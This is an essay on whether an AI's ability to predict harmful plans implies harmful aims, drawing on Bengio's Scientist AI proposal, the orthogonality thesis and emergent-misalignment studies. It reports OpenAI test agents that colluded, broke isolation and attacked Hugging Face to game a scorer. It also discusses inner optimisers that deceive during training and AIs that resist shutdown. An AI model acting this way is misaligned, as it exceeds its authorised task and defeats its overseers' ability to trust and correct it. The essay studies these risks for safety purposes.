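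AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This doesn't contradict Haigh's statement, because AISI was describing what the models can do and Haigh was describing what the test proves about real organisations, many of which are less secure than the simulation. Help Net Security reports that Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

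The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and the Zero Energy test used models more than a year newer, so the two sets of results don't justify concluding that AI is dangerous on computers and mostly harmless in a laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time at something its successors did every time, so a weak result for one generation of models is poor evidence about the next. The tests also measured different things. Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved with a model's help, whereas AISI measured what models achieved alone and didn't test how much they could help a human attacker.

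## Knowing how to do harm and aiming at it

In the Zero Energy tests, AISI told the models to attack a network, and they did. This is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it provides little evidence of what they would do if nobody had given them that goal. This difference is the basis of the main objection to the argument, which is that a system might be very good at predicting harm and never try to cause any.

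Someone who can work out how to rob the museum has a model of harmful plans. This is different from having a disposition to carry out such plans, which in an AI system is part of its propensity. Both are different from malice, which in this case means wanting to harm the museum.

### Who knows how to rob a museum

| | Can work out a burglary | Tends to commit one | Wants the museum to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
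| Detective | Yes | No | No |
| Novelist | Well enough to convince readers | No | No |
| Chess commentator | Only the chess equivalent | No | No |
| Hired burglar | Yes | Yes, for a fee | Not necessarily |
| Resentful amateur | No | Yes | Yes |

The clearest example is a chess commentator, who can find the best attack for White and then the best attack for Black without caring who wins. She could also favor Black and still give accurate commentary, so her accuracy doesn't prove that she is indifferent.

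The hired burglar has nothing against the museum and would guard it instead if that paid better. He still counts as a malicious actor because he aims at the theft, whatever his reasons. If anyone bears the museum ill will, it may be only his client.

We often treat a person's knowledge as a sign of intent. A man who has spent years studying one make of museum alarm probably had a reason, and the police would want to know what it was. That inference doesn't work for a language model, which learned about alarms because its training data included text about them, along with text about gardening. But this offers little protection, because anyone who already knows how to do harm can do it as soon as their aims change. A detective who knows how burglars work, for example, could become a competent burglar the same day he took a bribe.

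### The actor and the psychologist

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio contrasts an actor trained to imitate or please people, including sociopaths, with a psychologist who "can study a sociopath without acting like one." He wants to train AI systems to be like the psychologist.

Suppose a police transcript breaks off after an officer asks a suspect where he was on Tuesday night. The actor supplies the suspect's next line, "At home, asleep." The psychologist treats that line as something a suspect might say, and puts the chance that he really was at home at perhaps 15 percent. Bengio intends his design, the Scientist AI, to do what the psychologist does and treat everything people write as evidence about them and the world.

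A psychologist who predicts what a burglar will do and an actor who plays the burglar need much the same knowledge, and neither is a burglar. The difference between predicting and playing the part matters when the performance has real effects. An actor who plays the part convincingly in a real museum, with real keys, will open the door. Similarly, a language model that speaks as a harmful character can cause real harm if a scaffold, the software around the model, acts on its words, whether or not the model has any goals.

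In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares a trustworthy predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preferences about outcomes. The laws determine where a thrown brick will land, whether or not it breaks a window. But a predictor with limited time, unlike the laws of physics, has to choose which calculation to do first, and that choice already serves a purpose.

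### Prediction and steering

If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, which means bringing about some outcomes instead of others. Good predictors converge because they are all predicting the same world. For example, anyone competent at predicting the view from a window will expect the sky to be blue, grey or dark, not plaid. But two equally good generals on opposite sides of a war use the same skills to pursue opposite ends.

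Suppose the museum's predictor estimates the chance of a successful theft under three patrol rotas at 2, 5 and 12 percent. The head of security and a guard paid by the thief both trust these estimates, but the head of security picks the first rota and the guard picks the third. A better predictor might change the 12 to an 11, but they would still pick different rotas.

A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern makes the distinction more exact. Roughly, anyone who pursues outcomes efficiently acts as if they had a probability for each outcome and a number for how much they value it. Suppose the head of security and the corrupt guard agree that the chance of a theft is 2%, 5% or 12%, depending on the rota. If the head of security values a theft at −1 and the guard values it at +1, the rotas are worth −0.02, −0.05 and −0.12 to the head of security and 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12 to the guard. Evidence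 about the world can correct the probabilities, but it can't show that the guard is mistaken to value a theft at +1.

More training data and computing power may well remove a system's forecasting errors, because the score used in training penalises them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody has a comparable score for whether a system is steering towards the right outcome, so making it more capable won't correct a bad aim.

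They don't conclude that a system that only predicts would be safe. Good prediction requires some steering. To forecast something in physics, a system might have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change its plan. Even choosing what to think about next involves a little steering.

I think this shows that a strong predictor must pursue some aims, such as finding out whether the loading dock's door sticks, but not that those aims include theft. How much harm the system could do in pursuing them depends largely on what it can do to find things out. A system that can only choose which part of the floor plan to consider next has few ways to hurt anyone, while one that can send out other programs to gather information has many.

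### Orthogonality

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is the best-known version of the claim that an agent's skill doesn't determine its goals. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which the museum's predictor also needs.

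The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely. Bostrom notes that it doesn't make it easy to give a system the goal you want. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A highly intelligent system might not realise that robbery is wrong. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan brilliantly without that understanding. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on a Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he can still be excellent at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

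The standard argument for existential risk from AI combines the prospect of superintelligence with the orthogonality thesis. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think its use of the word "intelligence" is flawed. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to given goals, from general intelligence, and doubt that either sense alone can support both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both.

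His reply seems right about predicting thieves, which takes instrumental skill. A good predictor of people also has to predict what moral philosophers will write. It could follow every step of an argument against theft, or of a burglar's plan, without being moved to act on either.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more practical criticism, that a complete separation between intelligence and values is highly unrealistic. In living things, the two evolved together because both served survival and growth, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This claim is about how minds arise, so it can be true even if Bostrom is right about which minds are possible. It may also apply to AI assistants, since post-training shapes their skills and tendencies at the same time. But values that develop alongside intelligence aren't necessarily kind, since evolution also produced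 intelligent people who harm others.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, in which nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples apply only to the strong version. Bostrom himself describes environments that give agents reasons to change their goals. For example, if others can inspect an agent's goals, it may have a reason to adopt the goal of keeping its promises, so that they will trust it.

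The weak version is enough for the objection, which only has to show that we can't infer malice from skill, but it also means that we can't infer goodwill from skill. Bostrom concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would share the benevolence or humility that people associate with wisdom. The museum therefore learns very little about its predictor's aims from the quality of the forecasts. It would have to look at how the developers trained the system and what the system does.

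### How to recognise an aim

It is hard to tell whether a system has an aim by watching what it does, because systems with and without one can behave identically. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One uses the rules to search for the best move and the other looks up its move in a table of every position, but an observer couldn't tell them apart in an ordinary game.

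If we reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program loses to almost anybody. Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal.

That account needs a limit on what counts as a goal, because otherwise the second program has the goal of following its table. Shah admits he doesn't know how to set that limit in theory. Someone could also write a second table for the reversed rules, and the program would then pass the test. In a world as varied as ours, such tables would soon become absurdly large, but a tester can try only a limited number of changes.

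The alternative is to look inside the system for a goal and a search for actions that achieve it. Shah thinks an internal search of this kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be goal-directed. Many people pursue goals without choosing their actions by consulting a goal written into their brains, and a program could search thoroughly for actions that begin with the letter A without being goal-directed in any interesting sense.

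A predictor of thieves is an awkward case for the inside view. If it uses inverse planning, an investigator who opened it up would find a search for the best way to reach the painting, as they would expect to find in a thief. The two differ in how the search is connected to the rest of the system. In the formula from Baker and colleagues, the goal g is a variable that the predictor sets differently for each person, and the predictor then turns the result of the search into a probability instead of an action. A thief keeps the same goal and acts on the result.

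Both accounts are needed. A model harms people through its behaviour, but behavioural tests can miss an aim that appears only in conditions nobody has tried. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal that aim earlier, if researchers know which connections to look for.

### When a program carries out the forecast

Suppose someone connects a pure predictor to a robot in the museum. Every few seconds, a program prompts the predictor to predict what a certain well-known thief would do next in the robot's place, and the robot does it. The predictor still only makes predictions, and the head of security would get the same ones from it.

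If the museum bricks up the skylight, the robot goes to the loading dock, and if the dock is locked, it tries whatever the thief would try next. By Shah's test, the robot, scaffold and predictor together are goal-directed, with the goal of getting the painting.

Other changes show that the robot's goal comes from the thief. Suppose the thief wrongly believes that the skylight has an alarm. The robot then avoids the skylight, even though the predictor itself puts the chance of an alarm at 1 percent. A system with its own goal of getting the painting would act on that estimate instead. If the predictor is given evidence that the thief has retired, the robot stops stealing.

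Shah later added to his essay that agents which seem goal-directed only because they look to some other agent aren't goal-directed themselves. A commenter who had changed their mind on this wrote that they would now call such agents goal-directed, but still thought the difference was important. Commenters also discussed the table program. Its moves must have been selected from all the possible ones to serve some goal, but that goal can belong to whoever made the table.

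The robot's case is similar. I would call the whole arrangement an agent, because the museum can best predict what it will do by treating it as one. The content of its aim comes from the thief, who may know nothing about the robot. If the builder connected the parts to get the painting, the builder also has that aim, like a client who hires a burglar. But an engineer might have meant to connect the forecasts to a training simulation and connected them to the real robot by mistake. The robot would then steal the painting even though nobody involved wanted the theft to happen.

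Connecting the robot turned the predictor's model of a harmful plan into a disposition to carry one out, but it didn't change the predictor itself. Searching the predictor for malice therefore wouldn't reveal the danger in either version.

### Harm without malice

A system with its own goal can also do serious harm without aiming to. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate more digits of pi. More computers would help it calculate, and people who might switch it off would be an obstacle. He calls the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that resources and self-preservation, among other things, are useful for a wide range of final goals.

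In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been asked to break into software set up for the tests, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wrote that without proper safeguards, agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed."

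The fullest account of the agents' aims is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing grade from it. The agents could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra compared the agents to students with a stolen answer key and said they kept working together after they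 had found the answers.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, so wanting a high score for themselves doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

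In terms of the earlier table, these agents could work out harmful plans and were disposed to carry them out, but the investigators didn't find that they were aiming to hurt Hugging Face. They were looking there for information about the scorer that would be useful to them. They most resemble the hired burglar, except that nobody had assigned them this job. The incident is a concrete example of Yudkowsky and Soares' point that finding things out takes steering. It isn't evidence that a pure predictor would do the same, because OpenAI had given these agents goals to pursue.

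The judgement about motives also has weaknesses. It relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so we can infer little from the absence of malice in July about how far the same agents would go for a passing score.

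## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

The Scientist AI would learn only to predict, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues describe a training method that they argue is very unlikely to give it an aim of its own. The method changes what the system learns from, what counts as a good answer, and what developers may reward.

### Recording who said what

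A language model in pre-training learns to continue whatever text it sees, including lies and threats. The Scientist AI would instead learn from records of who said what, which Bengio and colleagues call communication acts. For example, its training data might contain the statement "On 3 March, the museum's director told the newspaper that the skylight has an alarm." If the director said this, the record is true whether or not there is an alarm. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can be recorded as a true statement that somebody said it.

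A much smaller part of the data consists of direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs. These go in as plain facts, in a different format, so that the system learns the difference between "someone claimed X" and "X".

The system also has to estimate whether the claims it reads are true. A component called the Explainer lists possible causes of the director's statement. It must include "the skylight has an alarm" and can add others, such as her wish to deter thieves. The predictor then gives each cause a probability. Users can later ask about the alarm in the format for facts and get the probability that it exists, rather than a prediction of what a person would say about it.

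Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, wondered whether a format learned mostly from mathematics and the hard sciences would work for subjects like psychology. Bengio replied that where the data are too thin, the system should give probabilities far from 0 and 1, as he intends. The meaning of a statement could also drift. "The skylight has an alarm" might come to mean "people say the skylight has an alarm", and the system would then report common opinion as fact. When someone asked after a talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this drift. He has arguments against it but can't completely rule it out.

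### The answer an honest predictor would give

The system is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities someone would reach by starting with a reasonable prior and updating it correctly on all the records. The prior covers every hypothesis about how the world works and favours those with shorter descriptions.

Suppose that, before the director speaks, the chance of an alarm is 50 percent. She would claim to have one 95 percent of the time if it exists and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't, because she might bluff. After her claim, the chance of an alarm is

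0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 61 percent.

Before she spoke, the same predictor would have given a 78 percent chance that she would make the claim. A model that only imitates text needs that estimate, but a guard or a thief wants the 61 percent figure.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every hypothesis about the world, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it, using a penalty that reaches zero only when all the network's answers match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data, and not on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong. For example, it will understate the risk if no record mentions that the skylight's latch is broken.

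### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no candidate model gains an advantage from the real-world effects of its predictions. Suppose developers have two versions of a model that explain the past equally well, so they let the museum try both for a month and keep the one with more accurate forecasts. One version exaggerates the danger so much that the museum closes its upper floor, and nothing unpredictable happens there afterward. That version would be kept because its forecasts made the museum easier to predict, which is the kind of advantage consequence-invariant training rules out.

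Consequence-invariant training rules out this comparison. Bengio gave an extreme example in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Without such training, an AI rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions might lie now so that people give it more computing power, or so that they kill one another, because a world without people is simpler to predict.

The predictor can still learn about consequences. Developers may train it to predict what would happen if the museum published a certain forecast, but they must not favour it for causing an outcome they like. They can add this month's events to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records. The rule may be hardest to follow outside the training code. A company that trains several predictors and keeps the one its customers found most useful has selected it for the consequences of its predictions, even if none of the training runs did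 so.

### The guardrail

Users would get answers from the trained predictor through a scaffold. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase exceeded a limit that people had chosen, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

Suppose the limit is a doubling of the odds, and the predictor estimates a 1 percent chance of theft if the scaffold withholds an answer. If releasing the answer would raise the chance to 5 percent, the odds would rise about fivefold, so the scaffold withholds it. If the chance would rise only to 1.2 percent, the scaffold releases the answer.

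Small increases can still add up, even if no single answer breaks the limit. If ten answers each multiply the odds of a theft by 1.5 and their effects compound, the chance of a theft rises from 1 percent to about 37 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that the series of answers would stay within an overall limit if the predictor were perfectly honest, and say that developers would have to check that assumption for each use.

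### Thieves inside an honest predictor

The Scientist AI may need the same inverse planning as any other predictor to forecast what a thief will do about a bricked-up skylight, and its design doesn't try to keep it ignorant of how thieves think. Bengio and colleagues write that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents "without being one." Like the psychologist in Bengio's comparison, the Scientist AI represents a thief's goal as a fact about the thief and has no goal that its own answers are meant to achieve.

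They add that an honest model of a hidden enemy should make the system more cautious. Suppose the evidence suggests that the night manager is passing patrol rotas to thieves. An honest predictor would then assign a higher probability to theft if the scaffold sends him tonight's rota, so the guardrail would be more likely to withhold it.

The proposal tries to close only one of the four routes by which knowledge of harmful plans could lead to harm, which is the system having an aim of its own. The guardrail might block a thief's request for a plan, but the safety guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse or questions designed to trick the system. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail.

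### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training never reaches the perfect posterior, so the developers will end up with one of a vast number of imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues want to show that this predictor probably won't be dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of a specified harm above an overall limit. Their argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it excludes harm from a single smaller mistake, such as one that leaves a door open.

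They sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same loss, meaning the same overall distance from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. The bound is then

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training, at most a share R of any band is dangerous. Training can multiply the dangerous share by at most C, so afterwards it is at most C × R, whichever band training ends in.

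Suppose R is one in a billion.

| C | Highest possible chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | One in a billion |
| 1,000 | One in a million |
| 1 million | One in a thousand |
| 1 billion | 100 percent, so the bound gives no assurance |

The value of the result depends entirely on the two numbers, and nobody has measured either.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because sustained harm takes many matching errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 risky exchanges each, while the predictor wrongly approves every message. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

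The errors' independence matters a great deal, though. Suppose a predictor wrongly believes that the skylight has a working alarm. It will then underestimate the danger every time somebody asks about the roof. If 1 percent of predictors hold that belief, 1 percent make all the resulting errors, however many there are. The paper's appendix allows for this problem mathematically. The rarity argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in a direction along which predictors commonly vary.

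Even a tiny R isn't enough if C is large. Bengio gives the example of the board game Go, where perhaps one move in a hundred is good and a player must find about a hundred good moves to win. Random play would win once in 10^200 games. But by rewarding wins, developers have trained programs that beat the best human players, which shows that training can find extremely rare things when the reward leads towards them.

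The case for a small C is that nothing in consequence-invariant training rewards harm. Among predictors with the same loss, training should not favor one whose errors form a harmful pattern over one whose errors form a harmless pattern. This seems right for direct rewards. The remaining danger is that something the training does reward, such as a compact way to make plans, happens to correlate with the harmful pattern. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentioned adding random noise to training as one way to get the guarantees. The paper lists the effect of noise on C as a question that still needs theory and experiments.

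Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by testing predictors in one band and finding many dangerous ones. Confirming the claim is much harder. To be 95 percent confident that R is below one in a billion, they would need to test about three billion random predictors from a band and find no dangerous ones. Collecting that many would be difficult because random networks almost never have a low loss.

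### What is proved and what is argued

Bengio and colleagues label their formal results as theorems and propositions, and call the rest claims, arguments and assumptions.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior doesn't favour one future over another that the prior treats identically | Proved within their model |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if a finite C exists |
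| R is small | Argued from the rarity of coordinated errors |
| C is small | Argued from the lack of a reward for harm |
| The network understands statements as people mean them | Assumed, with informal support |
| Answers from a perfectly honest predictor, taken together, stay within the harm limit | Assumed |

The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's estimate, which can differ from the harm that would actually occur. If the broken latch isn't in the records, a predictor that sends every guard away from the skylight could count as safe.

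Readers who doubt that C is small can use a simpler result in the appendix, which doesn't involve C. As training brings the predictor closer to the posterior, its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. However, this doesn't show that the predictor is safe at any particular point before it reaches the posterior.

### Prediction that needs planning

Yudkowsky and Soares' point that good prediction takes some steering is also an objection to this design. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they add that real AI systems don't have separate modules for predicting and steering.

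Bengio and colleagues reply that the planning can happen outside the predictor. For example, if the predictor is uncertain whether the loading dock's door sticks, a scaffold could list possible tests, use the predictor to estimate how much each would reduce that uncertainty, and use the guardrail to check whether any of them might hurt someone. The scaffold, whose code people can read, would then select the test. The predictor would receive the result as new information but would get no reward for causing the test to be run.

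This is a good answer for experiments, because they happen in the world and a program can list them. It is less complete for the planning inside a single prediction, because the Explainer has to learn which possible causes are worth considering, and that is a small amount of steering. Bengio and colleagues also allow a learned component to choose tools, provided that developers define success as a more accurate answer and not as an effect on the world. Such a component has a narrow aim, and Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that it stays narrow as the system becomes more capable. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a Scientist AI that uses tools to later work, so their paper doesn't settle the disagreement.

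A commercial version of the objection is that a system which only predicts would lose out to systems that act. Bengio expects his design to reason better than current models because it has to explain its data. Wiblin was sceptical, since AI companies would presumably have invested more in the approach if that were true. Bengio answered that the companies were focused on short-term competition and hadn't yet seen his mathematics.

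### Forecasts that change the outcome

Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the event it is about. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of an AI so trusted that people vote for whichever candidate it says will win. Either answer would be correct, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI gives, and it could choose the winner.

Other forecasts become inaccurate once they are published. Suppose the thief reads the museum's forecast. If it gives the skylight less than a 50 percent chance, the thief uses the skylight 80 percent of the time. If it gives 50 percent or more, the thief expects guards there and uses the skylight 10 percent of the time. No published number is accurate, and the closest, just under 50 percent, is still about 30 points too low.

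Bengio and colleagues handle both cases by instead asking the predictor what would happen if the scaffold published a particular number. That question has one correct answer for each number. The scaffold then looks for a number that would remain accurate once published. If there are several, it chooses among them by written rules that people have checked, such as preferring the one with the least expected harm. If there are none, it can publish the number with the smallest error.

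Someone still has to choose between the possible futures, but that choice is now made in written rules that people can see. Whoever writes those rules has considerable power over an election like the one in Bengio's example.

Bengio and colleagues also use a toy example to show how consequence-invariance can limit steering by the predictor itself. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25 and 75 percent is self-fulfilling. To bring the number to 5 from anywhere, a predictor would have to forecast "probably up" at both 3 and −3. But up and down are symmetric in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts "probably up" at 3 must forecast "probably down" with the same probability at −3, and therefore can't always steer the number to 5.

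The predictor could still steer to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Real situations are also less symmetric than this one. A museum's skylight and loading dock aren't interchangeable, so this form of the rule may do little to stop a predictor from favouring one over the other.

### An aim that nobody trained for

An inner optimiser is a part of a trained model that searches for outputs serving an aim its designers didn't give it. Because training checks a model's answers but not its reasons, a model with a hidden aim could answer honestly throughout training in order to pass, and mislead people later. Until then, its loss would be the same as an honest model's.

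Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor that matches the posterior on every question cannot mislead anyone, whatever its internal workings. An imperfect predictor could, but to cause serious harm it would have to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. The penalty discourages those errors, and the bound is meant to show that such predictors are rare. The predictor also has no memory between questions, which rules out plans that depend on carrying information from one question to the next.

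The penalty may be weaker than this suggests. Suppose 1 percent of training questions concern safety, and a hidden aim makes the model answer one in 10,000 of those falsely. If each false answer adds 10 bits of loss, the average loss rises by only a hundred-thousandth of a bit. Training might not remove such a small error, for the same reason it might not teach a model about rare burglars. A hidden aim also wouldn't need notes to stay consistent, since the same weights would produce it each time.

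The bigger problem is that an inner optimiser's errors would share a cause, so multiplying small probabilities together, as in the chatbot example, would give far too low a figure. If training tends to produce general planning machinery with aims attached, C could be large even though no reward depended on harm. Consequence-invariance removes one known cause of hidden aims, which makes them less likely than in a model trained to achieve results, but there may be other causes.

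Bengio and colleagues hope the Explainer would expose a hidden aim, because it has to state the basis for each conclusion in plain language, and the predictor has to give those statements consistent probabilities. They concede that a network could contain beliefs that never appear in its statements. Getting a model to reveal such beliefs is an open research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which they say their design only partly solves.

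### Hostile minds inside a prediction

To predict a very clever enemy in detail, an AI might have to simulate something like that enemy's thinking. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* considers an AI that tries to work out what alien superintelligences would do. The simulated mind might take control of the AI, or threaten it with something terrible unless it changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers. The page recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens, since no known task requires it to.

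A commenter on the page found the concern unconvincing, arguing that an AI with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, so the real task is to make sure it knows how far it can trust its own reasoning. The commenter also feared that strange-sounding warnings would make people dismiss AI safety altogether. The reply was that the danger arises when designers have deliberately limited what a powerful AI will do, because the AI could then contain a smaller, hostile mind without those limits.

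The Scientist AI is less exposed to threats than the AI that Arbital describes, because an honest predictor has no goals for an enemy to bargain over. It also answers in probabilities, which give a simulated con artist less room to persuade anyone than a long letter would. But the system can also show users the Explainer's statements, which are text and so leave more room for persuasion than probabilities do.

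Paul Christiano's malign-prior argument is harder to answer because it applies to the ideal predictor, which considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. Those beings could work out that a predictor is considering their universe as an explanation for its data. They could then reproduce that data perfectly until an important moment, when they produce a false prediction that serves them.

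Until that moment, the hostile explanation fits the data as well as the true one, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. Each extra bit halves an explanation's starting weight. The hostile explanation hardly matters if it is 10 bits longer than the true one, because it then gets about a thousandth of the weight, but it dominates if it is 10 bits shorter. Nobody knows how to compare the two lengths for the real world.

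The C × R bound doesn't help here because it limits how often training produces a predictor that departs dangerously from the posterior, and in Christiano's argument the posterior itself is wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that people could find a dominant hostile explanation by asking the system how it explains its data, and that such an explanation would raise the estimate of harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. Their reply works if the hostile explanation openly implies that harm will follow, as with the night manager, but not if the explanation also supplies false answers to the guardrail's questions.

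The argument doesn't show that current systems are in danger. A real network can't simulate universes, and the paper's posterior ranges over causal accounts of our own world, which allows fewer such explanations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a more immediate risk, in which a predictor answers a harmless question by predicting what a hostile AI would write, because it expects such an AI to exist.

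### Evidence from experiments

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. They set requirements for the process that would turn ordinary text into records of who said what, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, before the paper came out, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that his nonprofit, LawZero, planned. In one, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would train a larger existing model further with the new method. This is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, and Bengio said a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions.

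Both experiments would measure how often the models deceive people and whether they remain capable. A fall in deception would be encouraging, but only weak evidence about R and C, which concern rare patterns of error that an ordinary test is unlikely to trigger. Capability has already proved hard to measure. Bengio said that most of the open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) his team tried scored worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score after honesty training therefore wouldn't show that honesty had made a model less capable.

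## Language models that play harmful characters

The Scientist AI is still a proposal, whereas today's assistants learned to predict by continuing text. If a story has a burglar in it, the model has to continue the burglar's lines as well as the guard's. The same model later writes the assistant's replies when a museum asks for advice about its locks. What the model learned about bad characters might therefore affect what the assistant does, and researchers have tested this directly since 2025.

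### One model, many characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a model playing a part. The developer puts a short description of a helpful assistant before the user's first message, and the model continues the dialogue with what such a character would probably say. The paper builds on a 2022 forum essay that distinguishes the simulator (the model and the program that picks words from its predictions) from the characters it produces. The simulator can produce a thief and a guard in the same scene and, like a chess commentator, doesn't need to prefer either side.

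A language model doesn't commit to one character at the start of a conversation. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to twenty questions, a game in which a player normally thinks of one object and sticks with it. A chatbot may answer every question consistently and reveal that the object was a teapot, but then name a saucepan if the user has it generate the last reply again. Its answers only narrowed the range of possible objects. Each line of a conversation similarly narrows the range of characters who could be speaking, so a user can move the chatbot, on purpose or by accident, towards a part its designers never intended.

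On this view, a chatbot that threatens someone hasn't revealed its true self, because the base model has no voice of its own. That is only slightly reassuring because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, a person who sends money to a real bank account has lost it even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler. Their paper is about base models, and they were unsure how well the description would fit models after post-training.

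In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the idea of language models as playing characters still fits fairly well. In this account from Anthropic, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pre-training. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character.

One piece of their evidence is a secret goal that Claude Opus 4 made up. When the researchers had the model continue a piece of its own reasoning that implied it was hiding a goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI disasters. Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the goal probably came from what people have written about AI.

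### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can test the persona view. If it is right, teaching the Assistant one bad habit should also give it other habits of the kind of person who has that one.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes this earlier experiment.

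Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its limits. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A language model graded the answers to 44 questions, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

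| What the model learned from | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correct advice or secure code | No |
| Obviously wrong advice | Yes |
| Subtly wrong advice | Yes, at a slightly higher rate |
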